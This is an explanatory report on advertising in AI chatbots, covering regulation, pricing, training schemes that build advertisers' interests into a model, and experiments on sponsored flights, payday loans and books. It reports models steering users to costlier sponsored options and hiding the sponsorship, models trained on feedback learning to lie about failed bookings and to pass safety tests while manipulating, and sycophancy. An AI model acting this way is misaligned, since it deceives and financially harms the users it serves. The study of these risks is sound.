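In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy treats an ad as deceptive if people can't tell it is an ad and it misleads them into thinking it is impartial or comes from someone other than the advertiser. Xu and colleagues cite this as a reason to mark every inserted ad. An unlabelled recommendation that a company had paid for would clearly be a problem under this policy. The policy is much harder to apply to the dishwasher example, because no company paid for the advice to consider a new one, so a label would have no sponsor to name.

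Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify ads, say who is behind them and explain the main reasons a person is seeing them. Article 39 requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads. How far these duties cover a chatbot depends on whether it counts as one of these services. An archive would show researchers who advertised and when, which would make it easier to compare answers before and after a company started paying, but it would not include answers produced without ads.

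Much of the promotion on a platform can fall outside rules that focus on the ads the platform sells. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used simulated users to collect 1,346 ads on TikTok. Of these, 543 were formal ads and 52 were other promotional videos that disclosed their purpose. The remaining 751, or 56%, had no disclosure. In a chatbot, the equivalent would be promotion that arrives through web pages and tools, outside the labelled ad box.

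Some American politicians want to go beyond disclosure. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards in 2026 and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

### Who gains from an ad-funded plan

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly platform that sets the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. In the model, ads bring in money but make the service less useful. This can happen even if the answers stay honest, because people may trust the chatbot less or tell it less about themselves. In one survey the paper cites, 27% of 1,000 American users said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

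The model predicts that ads make some users of free plans better off and people who pay to avoid them worse off. As an invented example, suppose four people value each unit of quality at $1, $2, $3 and $4, where quality is measured after subtracting the harm from ads. The platform sets prices so that nobody prefers a cheaper plan to their own.

| Value per unit | Plan before ads | Gain | Plan after ads | Gain |
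|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | None | $0 | Quality 1, free | $1 |
| $2 | Quality 6, $12 | $0 | Quality 3, $4 | $2 |
| $3 | Quality 10, $24 | $6 | Quality 9, $22 | $5 |
| $4 | Quality 12, $32 | $16 | Quality 12, $34 | $14 |

The last person gets the same ad-free service but pays $2 more. Before ads, they could have switched to the $24 plan and gained $16, so the platform couldn't charge them more than $32. Ads make the $24 plan worse, so the platform can charge more for the ad-free service. The four people together gain $22 in both cases, but the benefit has moved from the people who value the service most to those who value it least.

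Good cheaper plans limit what the platform can charge for ad-free service, which gives it a reason to let those plans get worse. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on ads can leave users as a whole better off than either no limit or a complete ban. A limit improves the cheaper plans, which also restrains the price of the best one, while a ban removes the revenue that pays for free access. They also find that cheaper computing can lead the platform to show fewer ads and still earn more from them. These results assume a platform with no competitors. A rival with a good free plan would also restrain the price of ad-free service.

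The economic model assumes that an ad-free plan avoids the harm ads do. The plan does remove the ad box under the answer, but subscribers may be using the same AI model as everyone else. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether a company has tuned its AI model to favour certain products. If it has, and subscribers use that same model, their answers will also be biased, but without an ad label.

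## How training can carry advertisers' interests into the model

Companies keep retraining their models, which could bring advertisers' interests into a model even if the platform prices every ad fairly. An auction sets the price of an ad in one reply, whereas training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes in every reply, including those nobody has bid on.

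A company could deliberately train its model to write replies that advertisers will pay for. It could do so indirectly, by rewarding replies for something that ads affect, such as clicks, purchases or return visits. Or it could keep advertising data out of training but make several versions of the model and release the one that earns the most. Read literally, OpenAI's commitment to answer independence rules out all of these.

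### A model that is its own auction

*LLM-Auction*, by researchers at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, is the clearest case of deliberately training advertisers' interests into a model. Their model takes the user's question and profile and a list of ads with bids, then writes a single reply that includes ads. The trained model itself is the allocation rule, with no separate formula to turn the bids into an outcome.

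Training rewards each reply with a score:

reward = Σ (bid × predicted chance of a click) − 10 · (number of ads)² − 500 if an ad has the wrong format

Bids run from 1 to 100. The first term is the value to advertisers, and the other two stand for the user's experience. A reply without ads scores zero, no matter how good its advice is.

The training repeats these steps:

1. The current model answers questions, and users click on the ads or ignore them.
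2. A second model learns from those clicks to predict how likely a user is to click each ad in a given reply.
3. The current model writes five replies to each training question, and the formula scores them.
4. Training makes the best-scoring reply more likely, and makes any reply that scores more than 10 points lower less likely.

The click predictor needs updating each time because the retrained model writes replies unlike those it learned from.

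Suppose the airline that runs Flight B bids 60. A reply that recommends Flight B without mentioning Flight A has a 60% chance of a click, so it scores 0.6 × 60 − 10 = 26. If the reply adds that Flight A is $180 cheaper, the chance of a click falls to 40% and the score falls to 14. "Book Flight A", with no ad, scores zero. Training therefore makes both of the more helpful replies less likely, and the model learns to leave out the cheaper flight without being told to.

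The design also penalises KL divergence from a reference model, but this protects the no-ad answer less than it seems to, because the reference model already has the list of ads and an instruction to insert them where suitable. In the experiments, it put an average of 4.4 ads in each reply. In practice, each round of training also penalises divergence from the previous round's model rather than from the original. If every round reached its ideal result, six rounds would have the same effect as dividing the quality weight β by six. In the earlier flight example with β at 4, Flight B's chance would rise from 20% to 29% after one round, 53% after three and 83% after six.

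### What advertisers pay and what the tests measured

A truthful payment rule exists for this auction, but calculating the payments would require adding up terms for every possible reply. The researchers instead charge advertisers their own bid for each click, so an advertiser seeking the most profit will bid less than a click is worth to it. In the flight example with β at 1, an airline that values a recommendation at $2 would do best to bid about 56 cents. Flight B's chance would be 30%, compared with 65% under honest bidding, and the platform would earn 17 cents per reply instead of 47. Bidding below value makes the answer less biased in this example, though the platform could recover some of the income by lowering β.

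The researchers do prove that bidding honestly is the best strategy for a different kind of advertiser, one that wants as many clicks as possible while earning a fixed return on its spending. A hotel that makes $4 from each click and wants $2 back for every dollar it spends should bid $2, because a lower bid would only lose it clicks. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model.

The experiments used a small open model, 100 real ads and 15,000 invented questions, and another language model simulated the users. In a separate check, the simulated users' decisions about whether to click matched those of human annotators for 75% of the ads.

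| Method | Revenue per question | Share of ads clicked | Ads per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before auction training | 70 | 44% | 4.4 |
| Segment auction | 82 | 44% | 3.0 |
| MOSAIC | 107 | 55% | 3.3 |
| LLM-Auction | 171 | 76% | 2.4 |

LLM-Auction earned 60% more than MOSAIC while showing fewer ads. But the researchers held bids fixed and charged advertisers their full bids under every method, so the results don't reflect the lower bids that this payment rule encourages. They also didn't measure whether the advice got better or worse.

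One sample reply suggests that the problem could get worse. When asked for herbal teas for older people, the model before training suggested two to make at home, astragalus with goji berries and angelica with ginger, and then added an ad. After training, it recommended only American Ginseng Tea when that advertiser bid 41 and its rival bid 1, and only Progesterone Tea when the rival raised its bid to 100. The paper presents the switch as evidence that the model has learned to respond to bids. In this example, the model also stopped suggesting teas that nobody pays to advertise.

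Because the researchers drew new bids at random for each round, training didn't consistently favour any one brand, and the model seems to have learned to favour high bidders in general. A version trained directly on the simulated users' clicks also earned 170 per question on 100 ads it had never seen, compared with 66 for the untrained model. Real bids are less random, and if payday lenders outbid non-profit debt advisers every day, training could teach the model to recommend payday lenders even when it is shown no bids. A simple test would be to give the trained model an empty list of ads, but the paper doesn't report one.

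The auction is also harder to audit without a written rule. With the tilting formula, an auditor who had the bids and the reference model could recalculate each reply's probability. Here the auditor would have to run the trained model many times with different bids, and repeat those tests after every update.

### Selling the activity of neurons

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to sell influence inside the model, but without retraining it. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that becomes more or less active as the model processes text. To find the neurons linked to Delta Air Lines, the researchers give the model unfinished sentences such as "For a reliable flight on a major US carrier, I would book". They measure how much each neuron raises the probability of "Delta", subtract how much it raises the probability of rival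 brands, and rank the neurons by the difference. When Delta buys influence, the platform doubles the activity of the top-ranked neurons while the model writes.

Advertisers in the auction pay to have a number of neurons amplified. Each advertiser gets a menu of quantities and prices, which always includes zero neurons at no charge. The prices depend on its rivals' bids but not on its own, so it can't gain by misstating what the neurons are worth to it. In one example, a user wants to donate after a humanitarian crisis. With no neurons amplified, the reply mentions the Red Cross only briefly. With 200, at a price of 0.372, it adds more detail and a link to the charity's website. With 700, at 0.419, the Red Cross appears much earlier in the reply.

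The researchers tested 100 pairs of brands on each of three models and found that amplifying more neurons generally made a brand appear more often. Tripling the neurons' activity instead of doubling it often made the model repeat brand names over and over, while multiplying it by 1.5 or less had little effect. Amplifying several brands at once could make the text unstable, so the system scales the overall activity back to its original level. The brands affected each other somewhat, but how often each one appeared depended mostly on its own number of amplified neurons.

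The platform can protect users by giving the quality of replies more weight when it sets prices. In the experiments, this improved quality and reduced revenue, in one case to zero. But a language model scored quality as relevance and coherence, so a reply could get full marks while recommending the worse of two charities.

Yun and colleagues report no test of how amplifying the neurons affects answers to unrelated questions. Their method screens out neurons that also promote rival brands, but not neurons with other functions. A neuron that helps produce the name of the airline might also be active in an answer about river deltas. The platform can undo any such damage by switching off the amplification, because the weights are unchanged. A company that has trained an advertiser's interests into its model needs an older copy or another round of training to remove them.

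### Rewarding clicks, sales and approval

Training can carry advertisers' interests into a model indirectly, without using any bids. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot whenever a user buys something within a day of a conversation. Advice to keep an old laptop will rarely earn that reward, so the model will learn to give that advice less often, even if no laptop maker has ever bought an ad.

Meta already uses clicks to train a model that writes ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used past Facebook ads that differed only in their text to train a model, AdLlama, to write more like the versions with higher click rates. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those given AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained to imitate good ads. This shows that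 the method works commercially, and a company that recorded the clicks following its chatbot's replies could train the chatbot the same way. The trial is not evidence of biased answers, because AdLlama suggests wording to advertisers and doesn't answer users' questions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot by rewarding replies that were likely to receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot one to two weeks later. In a live trial, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the ordinary one, but its helpfulness score, measured separately, fell by 16%.

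That version also said "bye" four times as often, in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.7%, because users often gave hearts to messages that ended a conversation. A company funded by ads would probably notice this fault quickly, since shorter conversations leave less room for ads. It would have less reason to look for a fault that made conversations longer or more commercial.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on simulated sales. Each model wrote competing pitches for a product, language models playing customers chose between them, and the model learned from the winning pitches. After training, one of the models, a version of Llama, beat its original version about 56% of the time with both simulated customers and real people. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although it had instructions to be truthful.

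The 14% increase that El and Zou report amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. The other model's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15, while its sales barely changed. So the study gives only weak evidence that misrepresentation sold the products. These models were also writing sales pitches, whereas a chatbot is supposed to give advice.

Training on user approval can also reward more serious dishonesty. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the ratings of simulated users. In one test, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging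 harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encourage them, while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

### Choosing the version that people come back to

The best-documented case of user approval changing a major chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

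OpenAI also chose this version over others. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidates, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. These users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for flattery before release.

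OpenAI started withdrawing HH three days later and went back to the version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also too flattering, but it had improvements in maths, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose. For the same reason, a company could keep a model that favours advertisers if that model were the best at everything else.

ChatGPT carried no ads until February 2026, so this episode shows what approval and return visits can do without ad revenue. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return. Subscriptions also depend on people returning. Ads add to the incentive to bring people back, because a free user who visits twice as often can see twice as many ads, while a subscriber pays the same fee however often they visit.

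Choosing versions by revenue could shift a model's advice even if the differences between them were accidental. Suppose ten versions recommend replacing an ageing laptop in 50% of replies on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If versions that recommend it more often earn more, the top earner would do so in about 53% of replies. Repeating the process from each winner would raise the figure to about 65% after five updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. The calculation assumes that nothing else affects revenue and that the company measures it perfectly, so real drift would be slower. The drift would also stop if enough users noticed and left.

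LLM-Auction trained a model on simulated ad revenue, but no published study has tested using real ad revenue to reward a chatbot's answers or to choose between versions of the chatbot.

### Whether a preference spreads

A model trained to favour sponsors on shopping questions might do so only on those questions. Or it might learn a broader tendency, such as steering people towards spending money, and apply it when someone asks how to repair a dishwasher.

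There is some evidence that training a model on one subject can change its behavior on others. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive on other subjects. In Meta's trial, hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, yet the most strongly trained chatbot also repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. But unsafe examples differ from product recommendations, and saying goodbye is a much simpler habit than preferring a brand. None of these studies tested whether a commercial preference spreads to unrelated questions.

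A KL penalty might limit the spread, since it discourages all changes to the model's replies. El and Zou cite a study by Kaczér and colleagues in which such a penalty reduced the broader harm but also made the model worse at its task. A company training its model to earn money would face the same trade-off, because a stronger penalty would reduce its revenue.

### Safeguards and their gaps

A company could keep ad data out of training by excluding clicks, purchases and every conversation that contained an ad. This would rule out training like LLM-Auction's, but after training, the company could still choose the version of the model that earns the most. Ads could also influence training through return visits and ratings if the company still used those as rewards. Training only on feedback from ad-free plans would avoid some of this, but the model would then learn mainly from people who can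 afford to subscribe.

Filtering out bad conversations is less reliable than excluding whole categories of data. Williams and colleagues used language models to remove problematic conversations before training, which helped in some cases, but in others the trained model learned subtler kinds of manipulation. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but made the model look better on safety tests.

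A more direct check is to train two models from the same starting point, one with the ad-related data and one without, and compare their answers. Meta's training on hearts took 256 high-end chips one to two days per round, so a large company could afford to repeat such training. But two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same data. If Flight B's share of recommendations varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, two such models will differ by three points or more over a quarter of the time. Comparing averages of five models of each kind would reduce that to about one time in 50. The comparison would still miss any bias already in the shared starting point.

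Companies could also test brand preferences before each release by asking the model a fixed set of shopping questions and counting how often it recommends each brand. A higher count would not prove bias, because the brand may have improved its products. The counts would also not show whether the model had become less likely to advise buying nothing, and comparing each version only with the last would miss a slow drift. Bias is even harder to detect if the model favours a sponsor only with certain users. If Flight B's chance of being recommended rose from 20% to 70% for 2% of users, the average across all users would rise by just one percentage point, and a test that imitated only typical users would miss the change. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

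To avoid selecting models by revenue, a company could hide revenue figures from the people who decide which version to release. But they would still see how often users return, which partly determines revenue. An outside auditor would need access to the rejected versions as well as the released one to check whether a less profitable version gave better advice.

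## What models do when told which products are sponsored

A company can put a sponsorship cue in the system prompt to make its model favour advertisers, without retraining it. Unlike an auction, a cue has no explicit rule for weighing advertisers' money against the answer the model would give without ads, so the result depends on how each model already tends to balance its operator's wishes against the user's.

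### Two flights to Mumbai

Wu and colleagues measured this tendency in 23 models from seven developers. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights. One cost $500 to $699, while the other cost $1,200 to $1,500 but was on an airline named in the system prompt as one of three sponsors. They picked the airlines at random for each trial, so any bias a model had toward a particular airline should not affect the averages. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting (whether the model works through the problem in writing before it answers).

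The cue came in three versions. One asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, another asked it to try to guide customers towards buying them, and the third said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The models responded about equally to all three. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

In a second test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The model could simply help, or it could bring up the sponsor's flight as well. Five of the models behaved as follows:

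| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer chose the other | Hid the sponsorship when bringing it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

The last two columns average the study's detailed results across customers and reasoning settings. Claude's detailed results for the middle column range from 56% to 90%, although the study's text gives a range of 28% to 50%.

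A model that ignored both price and sponsorship would recommend each flight half the time. GPT-5.1 therefore behaved, on average, as if sponsorship cancelled out a price more than twice as high. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned first, so its 28% average implies a rate of about 56% when it answered directly. Across all the models, however, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points.

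Every trial in the experiment included a cue, so these rates don't quite measure answer bias. The rate without ads is probably low. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) had twelve models choose among five hotels with randomly varied features, and a high price cut a hotel's chance of being recommended by 30 percentage points. But choosing a hotel is a different task, so the true shift for flights is uncertain.

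### Better-off customers

The models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the widest gaps, 65% against 8%. (The study's introduction gives 74% and 27%, but those figures don't fit Gemini's overall average of 37%.)

The well-off and poorer customers differed in more than money. The well-off ones, such as neurosurgeons and lawyers, were flying to a concert, a retreat or a holiday. The poorer ones, who included warehouse workers and single parents, were dealing with problems such as a relative's care falling through. A model might therefore suggest a more expensive flight because the trip is for pleasure, rather than because the traveller is rich.

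Wu and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test in which they told the model how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. They fitted the results to a formula that can be written as

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β · (extra cost / customer's wealth) + γ · (commission in dollars)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and rises with p. In the formula, α is the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's loss and the company's gain. An extra $750 is half the wealth of a customer with $1,500 but less than 0.4% of the wealth of one with $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission.

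Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of customers with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% moved the rate up or down by at most five percentage points.

Telling a model which airlines are sponsors therefore works differently from an auction. Under the tilting formula, an advertiser has to bid more to move the answer further. In this test, a sponsor that paid a 1% commission got about as much favour as one that paid 20%, so the payment mattered only because it put the airline on the list of sponsors.

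Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

### Honest details and missing ones

In the second test, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Sponsorship influenced the answers through emphasis and omission, as in the studies of newspapers. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsor's flight, it described that flight more favourably than the customer's own choice 96% of the time. The airlines were random and the sponsor's flight cost far more, so a fair description would have favoured it no more than about half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsor's flight more favourably.

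The models left out the price in 21% of cases on average, mostly because of older models such as GPT-3.5. They didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases. The prompt didn't include an instruction to disclose it, and the customer didn't ask about it.

A model that rarely promotes a sponsor may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. Of the five models in the table, Claude was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never told the customer that the airline was a sponsor. Grok promoted the sponsor most and was also the most likely to disclose the sponsorship.

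In a different test, models had to solve a student's maths problem while the system prompt named three study services as sponsors. Every model tried to solve the problem rather than withhold the solution to send the student to a sponsor. Some then promoted a sponsor as well, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, but GPT-5.1 never did.

### Repeating the experiment

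Maier and colleagues reran the tests on ten open models not in the original study, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only two of the original 23 they could still use. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to the well-off customers.

The replication matched the direction of the original results more closely than their size. Only three of its twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. Both studies used language models to classify at least some of the replies, and the choice of classifier may explain part of the difference. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, while the smaller GPT-4o mini classified 71% that way.

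The judges' results differed even more on disclosure. GPT-4o classified 33% of all replies as bringing up the sponsor's flight and hiding the sponsorship, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model, classified only 5% that way. The 65% average in the original study also came from a language model's classifications, so it is less reliable than the figures on which flight a model chose.

The replication's closest match to the original looks closer than it is because the two figures are in different units. Maier and colleagues estimated α for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.81 and compared this with the original 0.86. But the original figure is a probability, while theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The gap is therefore about 17 percentage points, not the four or five they report. Both figures still show a strong leaning towards sponsors.

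Their first attempt at the replication had also gone wrong in three ways:

- They let the judge write only 64 tokens. Judges that reason before answering used up this allowance without reaching a verdict, and the software recorded every reply as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
- Several models put their answer in a field meant for private reasoning. The software looked in the usual place, found nothing and saved an empty reply.
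- The judge read the models' private reasoning as well as the answer. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge decided that the model had told the customer. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

These mistakes were in the replication's code, not in the original study, but anyone who audits a chatbot for advertising could make them too. The first alone would have made it look as if models hardly ever favour sponsors, and the third alone as if they almost always disclose sponsorship.

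### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request:

| What the customer adds | Sponsored choices, ten open models | Sponsored choices, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
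| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

When users asked for a table, 11 of the 12 models recommended the sponsored flight at most 1% of the time, and the other recommended it 8% of the time. A company instruction in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest was less effective, lowering GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

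The table may account for little of the improvement, because the same request also includes a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that rule alone produced 44.5 of the 45.9 points of improvement. The study did not test a table without the rule. The result therefore shows that a customer can override a cue by stating a clear criterion, but a clear criterion is hard to state for a hotel or a laptop, where "best" involves more than price.

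A customer also has to suspect a problem before asking for a table, and the table can include only the options the website gives the model. Maier and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask for these tables, and expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge. Both would help a traveller who has time to compare flights.

### Payday loans

In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user who needed money asked what to do. The user was short of rent, couldn't pay for a brother's insulin, or had gambled away all their savings. The system prompt named two payday lenders and asked the model to promote them "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders more than 60% of the time, including GPT-5.1 at 71%. Claude did so in at most 1% of replies.

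In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures are probably a little high, because the software counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against the loan. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but a sample that small would contain no warnings about one time in five even if 5% of the replies were warnings.

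Asking for a comparison would help this user much less. A neutral table of the two sponsors would compare one payday lender with another, and the user may not have time to look elsewhere. The replication did not test any of the protective requests on loans. It concludes that safety training is the only control left, and Claude's results show that a model can decline to promote a harmful sponsor. A platform could also refuse the lenders' money, which would not depend on the model's behavior.

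### Only following instructions

The travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, from View from the Wing, objects that the flight test shows only that language models follow instructions, which is usually good. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, since a rich traveller might gladly pay more for Emirates than for British Airways. The test chose sponsors at random, so the sponsor was as likely to be the worse airline as the better one, which largely answers the objection about airline quality.

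Wu and colleagues answer the main objection by saying that their cue was only a suggestion. A model could decline to favour a sponsor without disobeying, so its choice shows how it balances the two sides by default. This reply is only partly convincing for the flights, because a human sales assistant whose employer said to guide customers towards certain airlines would take that as an instruction, and most would follow it.

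The loan test is a better answer to the objection that the models were simply obeying instructions. Its prompt asked for promotion only when the user would benefit, so a model that followed it closely would rarely have recommended a payday lender to someone who had just gambled away their savings. Obedience also doesn't explain how two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, responded to an instruction that favoured the customer. After the researchers added a line telling them to act only in the customer's best interests, both recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every case, and often more than 90% of the time.

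The objection is also more about blame than bias. If a sponsor pays a website and the website's prompt changes the recommendation, the customer gets a biased answer whether the model was obedient or badly trained. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, notes that even a well-aligned model can act against its users if the prompt tells it to. Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts private, such as making their products harder to attack, but secrecy also keeps customers from seeing a sponsorship cue.

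As the blog says, the test is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steer their users in practice, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. A cue like theirs in ChatGPT's prompt would break OpenAI's promise of answer independence.

### Agents that shop

An AI shopping agent can encounter advertising without any cue from its operator, because the shops it visits carry ads. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested this in a simulated shop with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than any in the flight tests. The agent bought the best product every time when the shop had no sponsored placements, but only 63.3% of the time when the shop put labeled sponsored products near the top of its search results. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from none in 60 trials to 48. Unlike the flight experiment, this one included trials without sponsorship, so the whole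 difference is due to the placement.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found almost the opposite. Shopping agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag and more likely to choose one that the platform endorsed. Both results can be right, because a sponsored slot combines a label, which may make an agent less likely to choose the product, with a good position, which may make it more likely to.

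*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that agents often skip products in the middle of a list, and that position affects their final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. *CAVEAT*'s main result comes from the "low" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agent with more time to reason might have been less influenced by the placement.

*Ads for Agents* summarises a separate experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, in which the penalty for a "Sponsored" label weakened when the system prompt described the agent as working for a booking platform. A prompt can therefore change how an agent treats ads by naming its employer, without listing any sponsors.

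Ads can also reach an agent through the outside tools it calls, though these ads are still rare. *Ads for Agents* found signs of advertising on 579 tool addresses, or 0.57% of those it checked. Only 9.3% of the ads it collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 42% gave none of the information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About two thirds of the links hid their destination.

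Even a proper label may not reach the user. A hotel tool might return "Sponsored: Hotel Aurora", and the agent might write "I recommend Hotel Aurora". The study did not measure how often agents drop labels, but the flight tests suggest that some models would do it often. The study proposes that tools mark each ad in a separate data field, which the chat app would show to the user regardless of what the model writes. This would solve missing labels, though the ad could still influence the recommendation.

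### Whether users notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how people respond when a chatbot pushes sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so without promotion, people should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

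| Form of promotion | People who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High position on a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First position in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

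A sponsored book's position had little effect on people's choices, but when the chatbot used persuasion, people chose a sponsored book three times as often as chance would predict. Only 22% of people in the ordinary persuasion group noticed any steering. Those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, so the difficulty was in suspecting the chatbot at all.

The chatbots also differed much less than in the flight tests. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models under any form of promotion. A cautious model may protect the user when the cue is soft, but the choice of model seems to matter little when the model is directly ordered to persuade, at least when the product is a harmless book.

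The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent, but people still chose sponsored products twice as often as they would have by chance, and fewer than 15% noticed any steering. Because so few people noticed, the fear of losing customers, which restrains publishers in the economic models, would be a weak check here.

In an earlier study, Brian Jay Tang and colleagues put personalised ads inside chatbot replies. According to *Ads for Agents*, participants often failed to recognise the ads even when the reply disclosed them.

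### Labels and trust

In the book experiment, people who saw prominent labels and were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books chose a sponsored book only 5.7 points less often than people without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but the share who chose a sponsored book stayed far above the 20% expected without promotion.

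People did not seem to regret their choices much. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 to give up their book, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. The sponsored books were a random selection, so people who took the chatbot's advice may have got books that were about as good. The loss is much easier to measure when a customer pays an extra $750 for a similar flight.

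The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by one point in the search group, where the change could be due to chance. So some people thought less of a book once they knew why the chatbot had recommended it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the start, which suggests that many of them had not taken the labels into account.

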